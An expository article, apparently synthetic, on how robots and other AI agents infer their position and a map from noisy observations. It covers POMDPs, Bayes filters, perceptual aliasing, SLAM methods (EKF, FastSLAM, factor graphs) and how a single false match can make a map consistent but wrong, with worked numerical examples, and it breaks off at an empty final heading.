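# How an AI agent builds and trusts a world model from its own observations

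## What an agent can know from its own observations

In artificial intelligence and robotics, an agent is a system that receives information from an environment and chooses actions that affect it. A delivery robot takes in camera images and turns its wheels. A program that learns a video game by trial and error takes in pixels and presses buttons, and an agent built on a language model reads the text that a computer returns and types the next command. None of these agents has direct access to the true state of its environment. The robot's camera shows a stretch of wall, not the whole building, and one error message can have several causes. An agent must therefore infer where it is and how its environment behaves from the record of what it has observed and done.

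A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the term's meaning is still loose and defines it as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. A floor plan that an engineer drew by hand can serve the same purpose, although the agent didn't learn it. The older robotics literature, which supplies most of the mathematics, starts from that case.

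### States, observations and policies

The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, including the agent's own position. An observation is what the agent receives from its sensors or other inputs at one step, usually a partial and noisy view of the state. A robot's pose is its position and orientation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) represents the pose of a robot on a flat floor as two coordinates and a heading angle. The map is the part of the world model that records what is where, or which situations connect to which. It may be a grid of occupied and free cells, a list of landmarks with their coordinates, or a graph of rooms and doorways.

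The standard formal description of the agent's predicament is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a list of six things,

$$(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O).$$

$S$ is the set of possible states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the environment ends up in state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking that action in that state, a number that encodes the task. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O(o \mid s')$ gives the probability of observing $o$ when the environment is in $s'$. (Their version also lets the observation depend on the action, which makes no difference below.) "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state,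 earlier history does not help predict the future.

The agent sees neither $s$ nor $s'$. At step $t$ it has only its history,

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, has to work from that. A tempting shortcut is to ignore the history and react to the latest observation alone. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot in an office building would then do the same thing at every junction that looks the same. Some randomness in its choices helps a little, because a fixed rule tends to trap the robot in a loop. To act well, the robot needs memory.

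The agent does not need to keep the whole record of its observations and actions, $h_t$. It can instead keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states given that record: $b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$. If computed properly, the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the old observations would add no information about the present state. A single best guess is not sufficient because it omits how unsure the agent is. An agent that is lost should often behave differently from one that is not, for instance by looking for a landmark.

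### The Bayes filter

The procedure that keeps a belief up to date is the Bayes filter. The agent starts from a prior belief, often uniform when it has no idea where it is, and then repeats two steps. After taking action $a_{t-1}$, it predicts:

$$\bar b_t(s') = \sum_{s \in S} T(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s).$$

After receiving observation $o_t$, it corrects:

$$b_t(s') = \eta \, O(o_t \mid s')\, \bar b_t(s').$$

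The prediction step adds up, over every state the agent might have been in, the probability that it was there and the action led to $s'$. The correction step applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each state's predicted probability by the probability of the new observation in that state, and the constant $\eta$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Both steps rely on the Markov assumption, which lets $T$ and $O$ depend on a single state rather than the full history. Prediction usually spreads the belief over more states, since wheels slip and commands fail, and an informative observation narrows it again.

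With continuous states the sum becomes an integral, which practical systems approximate. A Kalman filter, in its basic form, represents the belief as one bell curve. A particle filter represents it as a set of sample states, with more samples where the probability is higher. The choice matters because a single bell curve cannot represent a belief with several separate peaks. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot with such a belief, almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh.

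### A ring of five cells

*Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011) introduces the filter with a robot that senses a door, drives forward a metre and senses a door again. In a smaller version that makes the arithmetic easy to follow, five cells form a ring, numbered clockwise, with doors at cells 1, 2 and 4. The robot has this map but does not know which cell it is in. Its sensor reports "door" with probability 0.9 at a cell with a door and 0.1 at a cell without one. Each move command takes it exactly one cell clockwise.

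Each of the five cells has a prior probability of 0.2. The sensor reports "door", so each door cell gets a weight of $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ and each other cell gets $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. The weights sum to 0.58, so after rescaling each door cell has a probability of 0.31 and each other cell 0.03. The robot then moves, which shifts every probability one place round the ring, and the sensor reports "door" again.

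| Cell | Door on the map | Prior | After first "door" | After the move | After second "door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 2 | yes | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | no | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 4 | yes | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 5 | no | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Cell 2 has a probability of 0.69 because it is the only cell that has a door and lies one step clockwise of another door. The other four cells each have a probability of 0.08 because the agent could be in one of them only if its sensor had made exactly one mistake.

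This run is lucky, because after the first reading and the move, the chance of a second "door" is only about 0.40. "No door" is more likely, and after that reading the robot would assign a probability of 0.47 to each of cells 3 and 5. One more step would not distinguish them, since the next cell clockwise has a door in both cases. The robot would have to go two steps further before the expected readings differed.

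### Places that look the same

Cells 1, 2 and 4 are an example of perceptual aliasing, in which different places or situations produce the same observation. The term dates back at least to *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991), which applied it to learning agents whose internal representation treats distinct states of the world as the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* illustrates the problem with a robot that can see only forwards. Whether the robot should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, but the view in front is the same either way.

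*Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space planning* (2016) defines aliasing more formally. Let $h(x, A)$ be the noise-free observation of scene $A$ from viewpoint $x$. Two scenes $A_i$ and $A_j$ are exactly aliased if there are viewpoints $x$ and $x'$ with $h(x, A_i) = h(x', A_j)$. A looser, probabilistic version requires only that the probabilities of the observation differ by less than a small threshold. The viewpoints can differ, so two quite different rooms are aliased if one looks the same from its doorway as the other does from a corner.

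More data of the same kind does not help an agent tell apart places that look the same. If the robot in the ring stays where it is and the sensor reports "door" again, the probability of each of the three door cells rises from 0.31 to 0.33, and further "door" readings only bring it closer to a third. The robot becomes surer that it is at a door but learns nothing about which one. Moving helps because it lets the robot combine readings from different cells, and cells that look the same have different neighbours.

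Movement can help an agent locate itself even when all the cells it might be in look the same. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four cells in which the third is a goal that the agent would recognise and the other three are indistinguishable. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and a move into an end wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts with a probability of one third for each of the three indistinguishable cells, then moves east twice without seeing the goal. Its belief that it is in the easternmost cell rises from 0.33 to 0.45 and then to 0.74. Not seeing the goal is evidence for that cell because two moves east from either of the western cells would probably have taken the agent to the goal or through it.

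The same contrast between a single look and a belief carried over time appears with real images. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) reports a test with a map made from one image sequence and a query sequence in which the window blinds hung differently. A method that matched each image to the map afresh repeatedly jumped to a similar-looking part of the map. A method that considered only the places still supported by its running belief stayed close to the true position. This is a single case, chosen to isolate the mechanism, and the paper does not present it as a score for the whole dataset. If the running belief settles on the wrong region, however, the second method no longer considers the right one.

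Because an agent learns by moving, a POMDP does not separate actions that advance a task from actions that gather information. Every action affects both the task and what the agent knows. For example, a robot that drives on to the next door delays its errand but learns where it is.

### Without the map

All of this assumed that somebody had given the robot a correct map. Without a map, the robot in the ring has to infer the doors and its position together, which roboticists call simultaneous localization and mapping. The formal setup changes little, except that the unknown layout becomes part of the state, so the belief now ranges over pairs of layout and position. With five cells there are 32 possible layouts and so 160 pairs. With twenty cells there are about 21 million pairs.

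The harder change is that an error about the robot's position can cause an error about the map, and vice versa. Suppose that the robot starts without a map, that each cell has a 50% chance of having a door, and that the wheels fail to move the robot one time in five. It reads "door", tries to move, and reads "door" again. It may have found two doors, or it may have stayed put and read the same door twice. A cell that has just produced a "door" reading will probably produce another, while a new cell is equally likely to produce either reading, so the second "door" raises the probability that the robot stayed put from 0.20 to 0.29. The probability that the next cell has a door is then 0.78, compared with 0.90 if the wheels were reliable, because the robot may not have reached that cell. If the robot had settled on a wrong answer about either its position or the map, it would have made a confident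 mistake about the other.

Aliasing also causes more trouble when the map is unknown. With a known map, a look-alike place adds one more peak to the robot's belief about where it is, and the map shows where that peak is. With an unknown map, the robot may conclude that two places are one and base all its later inferences on that mistake. Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, stress that these false matches agree with one another. A corridor that resembles another tends to resemble it along its whole length, so each wrong match seems to confirm the next.

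The robot cannot answer some questions however long it walks. If it does not know the size of the ring, its perfect sensor might read door, door, no door, door, no door, over and over. A ring of five cells would produce this sequence, but so would a ring of ten cells with the same pattern twice. To tell the two apart, the robot would have to get outside help or do something that changes what it observes, such as dropping a marker and counting the steps until it meets the marker again.

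An agent may be missing more than the layout. The robot in the ring still knew how its wheels and sensor behaved, but a language-model agent in unfamiliar software may not know what its commands do, in which case $T$ and $O$ are also unknown. Zhu observes that the history then remains useful even if the agent can see the full state, because past transitions are the evidence about how the environment works.

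A filter's output is only as good as the model it uses. When Kaelbling and colleagues restate the POMDP as a decision problem over beliefs, the agent's expected reward depends on what it believes. They argue that the agent still can't gain from wishful thinking, because the state estimator uses correct transition and observation functions and the belief therefore gives the true probability of being in each state. That argument is sound, but an agent that made the functions itself can't assume they are correct. If the door sensor in the ring is right only 60% of the time but the robot's model has it at 90%, the robot still assigns cell 2 a probability of 0.69, as before, when the correct figure is 0.27.

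Fox and colleagues encountered the same dependence in practice when their robots Rhino and Minerva gave tours in crowded museums. Visitors blocked the sensors, which broke the assumption that only the robot's own location systematically affects the readings. The researchers had the robots update their beliefs only with readings that very likely came from objects on the map. This worked with maps that were roughly right, but under the same rule a robot with a badly wrong map could discard the readings that would have exposed the error.

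An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to build a model of that environment from its own observations. The agent, and anyone else who relies on the model, also needs a reason to trust it, but the observations available for checking the model are often the same ones used to build it.

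## Estimating the map and the agent's position together

The robot in the five-cell ring had only 160 combinations of layout and position, so it could list them all. A robot in a real building cannot, because positions vary continuously and the map may contain thousands of objects. Gammelli and colleagues recount that simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) emerged as a research problem in the late 1980s, when Hugh Durrant-Whyte, John Leonard and others framed it as estimating a joint probability distribution over the robot's pose and the map.

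### One distribution over path and map

Let $x_i$ be the robot's pose at step $i$, $m$ the map and $o_i$ the observation at that step. Let $u_i$ be the odometry reading, which is the robot's own measurement of how it moved between steps $i-1$ and $i$, often from counting wheel rotations. The robot wants the posterior, the probability of each possible path and map given everything it has recorded:

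$$p(x_{0:t}, m \mid o_{0:t}, u_{1:t}) \;\propto\; p(x_0)\, p(m) \prod_{i=1}^{t} p(x_i \mid x_{i-1}, u_i) \prod_{i=0}^{t} p(o_i \mid x_i, m).$$

The terms $p(x_0)$ and $p(m)$ are the prior, which represents what the robot knew before it set off. Each motion term $p(x_i \mid x_{i-1}, u_i)$ measures how well two consecutive poses fit the odometry between them. Each observation term $p(o_i \mid x_i, m)$ measures how well one pose and the map fit the sensor reading taken there. The product is valid if the map does not change and the errors in different readings are independent.

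Stachniss, Leonard and Thrun (2013) distinguish two versions of the problem in *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*. Full SLAM estimates the entire path along with the map, as in the formula. Online SLAM estimates only the current pose and the map, which is what a robot needs to decide where to drive next. Summing the full estimate over all the earlier poses gives the online estimate, which the Bayes filter computes one step at a time.

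The robot starts with neither its path nor the map, and it can't solve for either one first because every observation term contains both a pose and the map. If it knew its path, it could place each landmark separately, and if it knew the map, it could find its pose with the Bayes filter alone.

In *A Statistical Approach to Simultaneous Mapping and Localization for Mobile Robots*, Araneda, Fienberg and Soto (2007) tried estimating the map and the robot's path in separate steps, using 3,354 readings from a robot that drove through an office building at Carnegie Mellon University. Their first algorithm estimated the path from odometry alone and then placed the obstacles around it, but it never recovered from the odometry errors. Their second algorithm used the laser to estimate the distances to obstacles without odometry, then fitted the path. This approach is more promising because laser errors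 do not accumulate as the robot drives. However, distances measured from different places must all fit the same building, and the researchers could not account for those restrictions exactly. The version that recovered from the odometry errors relaxed the restrictions and used odometry and laser readings together to estimate each location.

Odometry errors can become very large. Stachniss and colleagues show the path of a vehicle in Victoria Park, Sydney, reconstructed from its controls alone. After 30 minutes of driving, the estimated position was well over 100 metres from the GPS position.

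### One robot and one landmark

In the smallest useful case, a robot moves along a straight line. It starts at 0, which it treats as exact, and measures a landmark at 10 with a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared error, so the typical error here is about 1. The robot then drives forward, and its odometry measures a movement of 5 with a variance of 4. Its sensor now measures the landmark 4 ahead, again with a variance of 1.

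Before that second measurement, the robot's best estimates are 5 for itself and 10 for the landmark. The two errors are independent because one came from the wheels and the other from the sensor. The robot therefore predicts a distance of 5, and the reading of 4 falls short by 1. The variance of this discrepancy is the sum of three variances, for the robot, the landmark and the new reading:

$$S = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.$$

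The Kalman filter corrects each estimate by the discrepancy times a gain. The gain is the covariance between that estimate and the predicted distance, divided by $S$. For the landmark it is $1/6$. For the robot it is $-4/6$, with a minus sign because a robot further forward would be closer to the landmark. The corrected estimates are

$$x_1 = 5 + \left(-\tfrac{4}{6}\right)(-1) = 5.67, \qquad m = 10 + \tfrac{1}{6}(-1) = 9.83.$$

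The same gains reduce the robot's variance to $4 - 4^2/6 = 1.33$ and the landmark's to $1 - 1^2/6 = 0.83$. They also raise the covariance between the two from zero to $0 - (-4)(1)/6 = 0.67$.

| | Before the second measurement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's position | 5.00 | 5.67 |
| Variance of the position | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| Landmark's position | 10.00 | 9.83 |
| Variance of the landmark | 1.00 | 0.83 |
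| Covariance of the two | 0.00 | 0.67 |

A simpler way to get these numbers is to compare two estimates of the landmark's position. The sensor reading from the start puts the landmark at 10, while the reading from the robot's new position puts it at 5 + 4 = 9. The update divides this difference of 1 among the odometry and the two sensor readings in proportion to their variances, so the odometry is adjusted by four sixths and each reading by one sixth.

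The two errors are now correlated because the second reading depended on the positions of both the robot and the landmark. If the robot is actually further forward than 5.67, the landmark is probably further forward than 9.83 too, since the distance between them is fairly certain. The variance of that distance is $1.33 + 0.83 - 2 \times 0.67 = 0.83$. A robot that kept the two variances but discarded the covariance would calculate a variance of 2.17, which is higher than that of the single reading it has just taken.

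Discarding the covariance also stops a correction to the robot's position from correcting the landmark's. Suppose the robot passes a surveyed marker and learns that its own position is exactly 6.67, one unit further on than it had estimated. With the covariance, the filter moves the landmark by $0.67/1.33$ of a unit, to 10.33, and cuts its variance to 0.50. This is right, because the first reading puts the landmark at 10, the second now puts it at 10.67, and their average is 10.33. Without the covariance, the landmark would stay at 9.83, even though the robot had mapped it partly from a position that was wrong.

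The errors get worse if the robot stands still and keeps measuring the same landmark. More readings give a more precise distance between the two, but they contain no new information about how far either is from the start. The variance of the robot's position should never fall below 0.80, and after ten readings it should be 0.86. A filter that discards the covariance after every reading gives 0.13 after ten readings and approaches zero with more, because it treats the landmark's error as independent of the robot's and so counts each reading as new evidence of the robot's position.

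When a robot maps many landmarks while unsure of its own position, the errors in their estimated positions are correlated. A row of landmarks mapped this way shares roughly the same error, so learning more about the position of one helps correct the rest. Stachniss and colleagues say this spread of information through the map is probably the most important property of the SLAM posterior.

### How a loop closure corrects the path

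In a loop closure, the robot recognizes a place it visited before, then corrects its map and pose. The correction divides a disagreement in the same way, but spreads it over a longer chain of measurements.

A robot drives out along a corridor and back in four legs. Its odometry reports movements of +5, +5, −5 and −4, each with a variance of 1, so it estimates its final position as 1. Its camera then recognises the starting place, and comparing the two views gives a distance of 0 from the start, also with a variance of 1. The two estimates differ by 1. All five measurements have the same variance, so each is adjusted by a fifth of that difference.

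| Position after | From odometry | After the loop closure | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg 1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Leg 2 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Leg 3 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Leg 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

The correction grows along the path because each later position depends on more legs. The estimated position of the far end of the corridor moves by 0.4, even though the robot has observed nothing there since it turned round, and the estimated positions of any landmarks it mapped from there move too. If one of the legs had crossed a slippery floor and had a larger variance, it would have received a larger share of the correction. In two dimensions, the headings change as well. This matters because an early heading error of one degree displaces a point 100 metres further on by about 1.7 metres.

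Cadena, Carlone and colleagues (2016), in *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping*, ask whether robots still need to estimate the map and their position together now that odometry has improved. Methods that combine a camera with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, drift by less than 0.5% of the distance travelled. Over a kilometre that can still be several metres, enough to put the robot in the wrong corridor. But their main reply is that a robot needs loop closures to learn the shape of its environment. A robot that ignores them treats the world as one endless corridor. Once it recognises that the corridor crosses itself, it can find shortcuts between places far apart along its path but close together in the building.

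A typical system finds loop closures by condensing each place into a short numerical description, searching earlier descriptions for similar ones and checking whether the two views fit together geometrically. Rollo (2026), in *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding*, describes such a procedure for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Whenever the robot has moved or turned far enough, the system saves a small local map and compares its description with the earlier ones. If it finds a match, it tries to align the local map with those around the earlier place. It adds the loop closure, re-estimates the poses and corrects the trajectory and map only if the alignment succeeds. Designers tend to make these checks strict and accept some missed loops, because a false match would spread its error through the path.

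### Positions relative to what?

In the one-landmark example, adding 100 to the robot's two positions and to the landmark's position doesn't change how well they fit the odometry reading of 5 and the measured distances of 10 and 4. This remains true however far the robot drives, because odometry and distance readings depend only on differences between positions. On a flat floor, rotating the whole map and path together doesn't affect the fit either.

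The robot's start at 0 with no variance was therefore a choice of coordinates, not a measurement. This choice is usual in SLAM. Gammelli and colleagues start their filter with the robot at the origin with zero variance, and give the landmarks, whose positions are still unknown, variances that are in principle infinite. The 5.67 in the example is a distance from the starting point. To turn it into a position in the building, the robot needs an outside reference, such as GPS or the surveyed marker.

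A single camera also leaves the overall scale undetermined. A film shot in a room looks the same as one shot in a perfect half-size model of it with the camera moving half as far. A second camera at a known distance from the first, an inertial sensor, or an object of known size would determine the scale.

### The extended Kalman filter

The earliest SLAM systems used the extended Kalman filter, or EKF. The ordinary Kalman filter was exact in the one-landmark example because all the relationships there were linear. A real robot turns, so sines and cosines of its heading enter the equations. The EKF replaces each curve with its tangent at the current best estimate, then proceeds as in the example.

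It stores a list of best estimates, with three numbers for the pose and two for each of $N$ landmarks, and a covariance matrix with $(3+2N)^2$ entries. When the robot moves, the filter shifts the pose, increases its variance and leaves the landmark estimates alone. When an observation arrives, the filter must decide which landmark produced it. For each candidate it predicts an observation $\hat o$ and computes the squared Mahalanobis distance,

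$$d^2 = (o - \hat o)^\top S^{-1} (o - \hat o),$$

which compares the discrepancy with its expected variance $S$. In the one-landmark example this is $1^2/6 = 0.17$, a comfortable match. The filter picks the candidate with the smallest distance, or treats the observation as unmatched if even that one exceeds a threshold. It then corrects the pose and every landmark at once through the covariances, and adds newly found landmarks to the list.

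Storing and updating all those covariances takes a lot of memory and computation. A map of 100 landmarks needs a matrix of about 41,000 entries and one of 1,000 landmarks needs about 4 million, and a single observation can change any of them. The filter also computes each tangent only once, at an estimate that may later prove wrong, and cannot recompute it. The resulting errors build up and can make the filter's uncertainty estimates too small. The filter also keeps only one match for each observation, so an early mistake stays in the map.

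The EKF is still useful despite these drawbacks. Cadena and colleagues point to EKF systems that combine cameras with inertial sensors and perform as well as the best alternatives. These systems usually draw their tangents at an accurate estimate, so the approximation causes less error.

### Particle filters

A particle filter could avoid the tangents, but each of its guesses would have to specify a pose and a complete map. The number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities, and a map of 100 landmarks already has 200 coordinates. FastSLAM, which Michael Montemerlo and colleagues introduced in 2002, gets round this by splitting the posterior:

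$$p(x_{0:t}, m \mid o_{0:t}, u_{1:t}) = p(x_{0:t} \mid o_{0:t}, u_{1:t}) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(m_n \mid x_{0:t}, o_{0:t}).$$

Here $m_n$ is the position of landmark $n$. The landmarks' errors were correlated only because the robot observed them all from an uncertain path, so they become independent if the path is given. FastSLAM therefore uses guesses only for the path. Each particle holds one possible path and a separate small bell curve for each landmark, calculated as if that path were true.

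Two particles are enough to show how FastSLAM works in the one-landmark example. After the robot moves, FastSLAM draws a new position for each particle from the motion model, giving 5 and 6. Both particles have the landmark at 10 with a variance of 1, so the expected sensor readings are 5 and 4 respectively. The actual reading is 4, which gives the particle at 6 a weight of 1 relative to 0.78 for the particle at 5. FastSLAM then draws a new set of particles with replacement, in proportion to these weights, so guesses that fit the reading tend to multiply and the others tend to disappear. It then updates the landmark estimate in each surviving particle. At position 5, the reading implies a landmark at 9, which averages with the earlier 10 to give 9.5. At position 6, it implies 10, so the estimate doesn't change.

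The covariance of 0.67 is still present in the differences between particles. If one particle is a unit further forward than another, its landmark is half a unit further forward. The Kalman filter moved the landmark in the same ratio when the robot passed the surveyed marker.

With $K$ particles, FastSLAM stores $K$ paths and $K \times N$ small bell curves. Using a tree-shaped data structure, each update takes time proportional to the number of particles times the logarithm of the number of landmarks. Different particles can also match the same observation to different landmarks. This lets FastSLAM keep both possibilities until later readings favour one of them, while an EKF has to choose at once.

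The weak point is the repeated redrawing. After a long drive, all the surviving particles may descend from a few ancestors and so share one version of the early path. If that version is wrong, no particle with a better one is left when the robot closes the loop. Researchers call this particle depletion. Using more particles delays it, but designers often set the number by an educated guess. Stachniss and colleagues conclude that the known remedies help but don't eliminate the problem, especially where a robot drives loops within loops.

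### Factor graphs and least squares

The approach that most current systems use keeps the whole path and searches for the single most probable combination of path and map. Taking the negative logarithm of the posterior turns its product into a sum. If the errors follow bell curves and the prior on the map is uninformative, the task becomes a least-squares problem:

$$\min_{x_{1:t},\, m} \; \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert x_i - g(x_{i-1}, u_i) \rVert^2_{R_i^{-1}} + \sum_{i=0}^{t} \lVert o_i - h(x_i, m) \rVert^2_{Q_i^{-1}},$$

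with $x_0$ fixed at the origin. The function $g$ predicts the next pose from the odometry and $h$ predicts the observation. The subscripts indicate that each squared error is divided by its variance, or multiplied by the inverse of its covariance matrix, so a precise measurement counts for more.

For the one-landmark example the sum is

$$\frac{(x_1 - 5)^2}{4} + (m - 10)^2 + (m - x_1 - 4)^2.$$

Setting its derivatives to zero gives two equations, $1.25\,x_1 - m = -2.75$ and $-x_1 + 2m = 14$, whose solution is again $x_1 = 5.67$ and $m = 9.83$. Inverting the matrix of coefficients gives the variances 1.33 and 0.83 and the covariance 0.67. Cadena and colleagues note that filtering and optimisation always give the same estimate when the equations are linear and the errors follow bell curves, but can differ otherwise.

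A factor graph is a diagram of this sum, with a node for each unknown pose or landmark and a factor for each measurement, connecting the nodes it involves. Stachniss and colleagues compare it to a set of masses joined by springs. Each measurement is a spring with a preferred length, and more precise measurements are stiffer springs. The best estimate is the arrangement that stores the least energy in the springs. A loop closure adds a spring between two distant parts of the path, which shifts all the masses between them.

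To solve the problem, the system starts from an initial guess, usually based on odometry, and replaces the curves with their tangents at that point. It solves the resulting linear equations, moves to the solution and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Because it redraws the tangents each time, it avoids the EKF's difficulty with old mistakes. The equations are quick to solve because most pairs of nodes share no measurement, so most coefficients are zero. By 2016, according to Cadena and colleagues, standard software could handle tens of thousands of variables in a few seconds. Other solvers reuse the previous solution and recompute only what a new measurement affects, so the robot can run them while it drives.

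The drawback is that the graph grows with time as well as with the size of the building. A robot that cleans the same floor every night keeps adding poses, and the many connections between them reduce the advantage of having mostly zero coefficients. Some systems therefore merge or delete old nodes.

The search can also settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so a good initial guess matters. It returns only one path and one map, so where a particle filter would have kept two interpretations of an ambiguous corridor, the result shows only the one the search reached. The covariance matrix describes the uncertainty around that solution but does not show whether another exists. Even so, Cadena and colleagues regard optimisation as more accurate and efficient than the original filtering methods. Gammelli and colleagues recommend it for large areas with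 many loops, and suggest filters where computing power is limited and each update has to finish on time.

### Systems that use learned reconstruction

All three methods need something to turn raw sensor data into measurements. For cameras, this used to mean finding distinctive corners in each image, matching them between images and calculating where they lay in space. Neural networks can now do much of that work. DUSt3R and its successor MASt3R take two photographs and output a three-dimensional position for every pixel, without needing the camera's focal length or other internal settings. A later network, VGGT, processes up to hundreds of images in one pass and also outputs the camera poses.

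The older mathematics is still needed. A long video has too many frames for the network to process in one pass, so systems divide it into sections, have the network reconstruct each as a submap with its own coordinates, and then have to join the submaps. According to *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (2026), MASt3R-SLAM was the first system to run SLAM in real time with such a network, and the original VGGT-SLAM was the first to build and align VGGT submaps as the video came in. *VGGT-SLAM++* (2026) also uses a network to produce submaps, an optimiser to align them and a detector to find loop closures.

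The missing reference is a larger problem here than for the robot on a line. Placing a map on a flat floor takes three numbers, two for position and one for rotation. In three dimensions it takes six, plus a seventh for scale if the map comes from a single camera. *Accelerating Transformer-Based Monocular SLAM via Geometric Utility Scoring* (2026) explains that when the camera's internal settings are also unknown, the ambiguity can have 15 degrees of freedom. A reconstruction can then fit the images even if it is stretched or skewed enough to distort right angles. VGGT-SLAM estimates all 15 when it joins two submaps.

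Other systems try to prevent the ambiguity in scale. *S-MUSt3R* (2026) uses a network that outputs distances in physical units, which a robot can use directly. *ProManO* (2026), like other recent systems, uses an inertial sensor to supply the missing scale.

*FoundationSLAM* (2025) compares the accuracy of several of these systems, although it does so to present a competing system of its own. On 7-Scenes, a set of indoor recordings, it reports a trajectory error of 4.7 cm for MASt3R-SLAM and 6.7 cm for VGGT-SLAM. Although MASt3R-SLAM estimated the trajectory more accurately, its reconstructed surfaces had a larger error, at 6.6 cm compared with 5.5 cm for VGGT-SLAM.

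Centimetre figures like these come from rooms, where distances are too short for much drift. They can also exclude errors in overall position, orientation and scale, because researchers commonly shift, rotate and rescale an estimated trajectory to fit the ground truth before comparing the two, as *Accelerating Transformer-Based Monocular SLAM via Geometric Utility Scoring* does. After that adjustment, a system that recovered the shape of a path perfectly but estimated the room at twice its real size would show no error.

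A learned network also brings assumptions from its training data. On EuRoC, a set of recordings from a small drone with grayscale cameras, MASt3R-SLAM's trajectory error was only 4.1 cm, but its surface error rose to 8.5 cm. *FoundationSLAM* tentatively attributes the poor reconstruction to the network never having been trained on grayscale images. An engineer can read the assumptions of a hand-written sensor model in its equations, but this one was discovered only when somebody ran the system on a different kind of camera and compared the result with accurate measurements of the room.

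## How a map can be consistent and still wrong

A Kalman filter, a particle filter and a least-squares solver all need each observation to be matched to a landmark or place. Roboticists call this step data association. It is trivial when there is only one landmark, but in a building with forty identical doors, the robot has to decide which door it is seeing at almost every reading. A wrong match can distort the map without creating any contradiction in it.

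Cadena and colleagues separate short-term data association, which follows a feature from one camera frame to the next, from long-term association, which matches a new observation to a place stored much earlier. Short-term association is fairly easy because the camera barely moves between frames. Long-term association, which includes loop closure, is harder because the robot's estimated pose has drifted and the place may look different. Rollo points out that a false match can corrupt the entire map, while a missed match leaves the drift uncorrected.

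No known algorithm finds the best set of matches efficiently in every case. *Robust Incremental Smoothing and Mapping (riSAM)* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard when places look alike, so practical systems only approximate a solution. Richer descriptions of places help. *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), a survey, recommends recognising objects as well as comparing raw appearance, because appearance alone is less reliable under aliasing and changes of viewpoint. Recognising objects still can't distinguish two identical corridors, since the objects in them are identical too.

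### One false match

Suppose corridors A and B run parallel, 6 metres apart, and look identical. A robot leaves corridor A and takes a long route of nine legs to the entrance of corridor B. Only its sideways distance from corridor A matters. Each leg adds a variance of 1 to the odometry's estimate of that distance, so the robot arrives with an estimate of 6 metres, which happens to be exactly right, and a variance of 9.

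The camera then matches the entrance of B to the stored view of A, and reports a sideways distance of 0 with a variance of 1. The discrepancy of 6 is spread over ten equally uncertain measurements, so each leg shifts by 0.6. The robot's estimated position moves to 0.6. A room that it mapped at the end of the fifth leg moves by 3 metres, although the robot has not been back there. The robot now drives down corridor B and matches two doors to the corresponding doors of corridor A. (For simplicity, this short drive adds no sideways error.)

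| Reading | Discrepancy | Its variance | Squared normalised error | Position after | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odometry only | – | – | – | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| Entrance of B taken for A | 6.00 | 10.00 | 3.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| First door | 0.60 | 1.90 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Second door | 0.32 | 1.47 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The squared normalised error (the squared Mahalanobis distance) falls with each reading, so the doors seem to confirm the false match. They fit only because the first match had already moved the robot's estimated position to corridor A.

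After the false match, a correct reading looks like a mistake. Suppose the robot looks out of a window and sees a water tower it mapped from corridor A. The sighting gives the robot's position as 6, again with a variance of 1. This reading would have fitted perfectly before the false match, but now its squared normalised error is 25. Cadena and colleagues describe the same problem in real systems, where accepting one false match degrades the estimate and makes later false matches harder to recognise.

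### The statistical gate

The simplest defence is a gate, the threshold on the squared normalised error above which the extended Kalman filter leaves an observation unmatched. For a single measured quantity, this error stays below 3.84 in 95% of cases, provided that the match is right, the reported variances are correct and the errors follow bell curves. The reading in the one-landmark example has a value of 0.17, so it passes easily.

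The limit of 3.84 would also have accepted the false match at the entrance to corridor B, which scored 3.60. If better odometry had reduced the variance from 9 to 4, the same match would have scored 7.2 and been rejected. The gate is therefore most permissive when the robot is least certain of its position, which is also when the robot most needs a loop closure. A stricter limit would reject more true matches, and this one already rejects one in twenty.

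After the false matches, the gate does harm. It accepts more doors from the wrong corridor and refuses the water tower.

### Keeping several hypotheses

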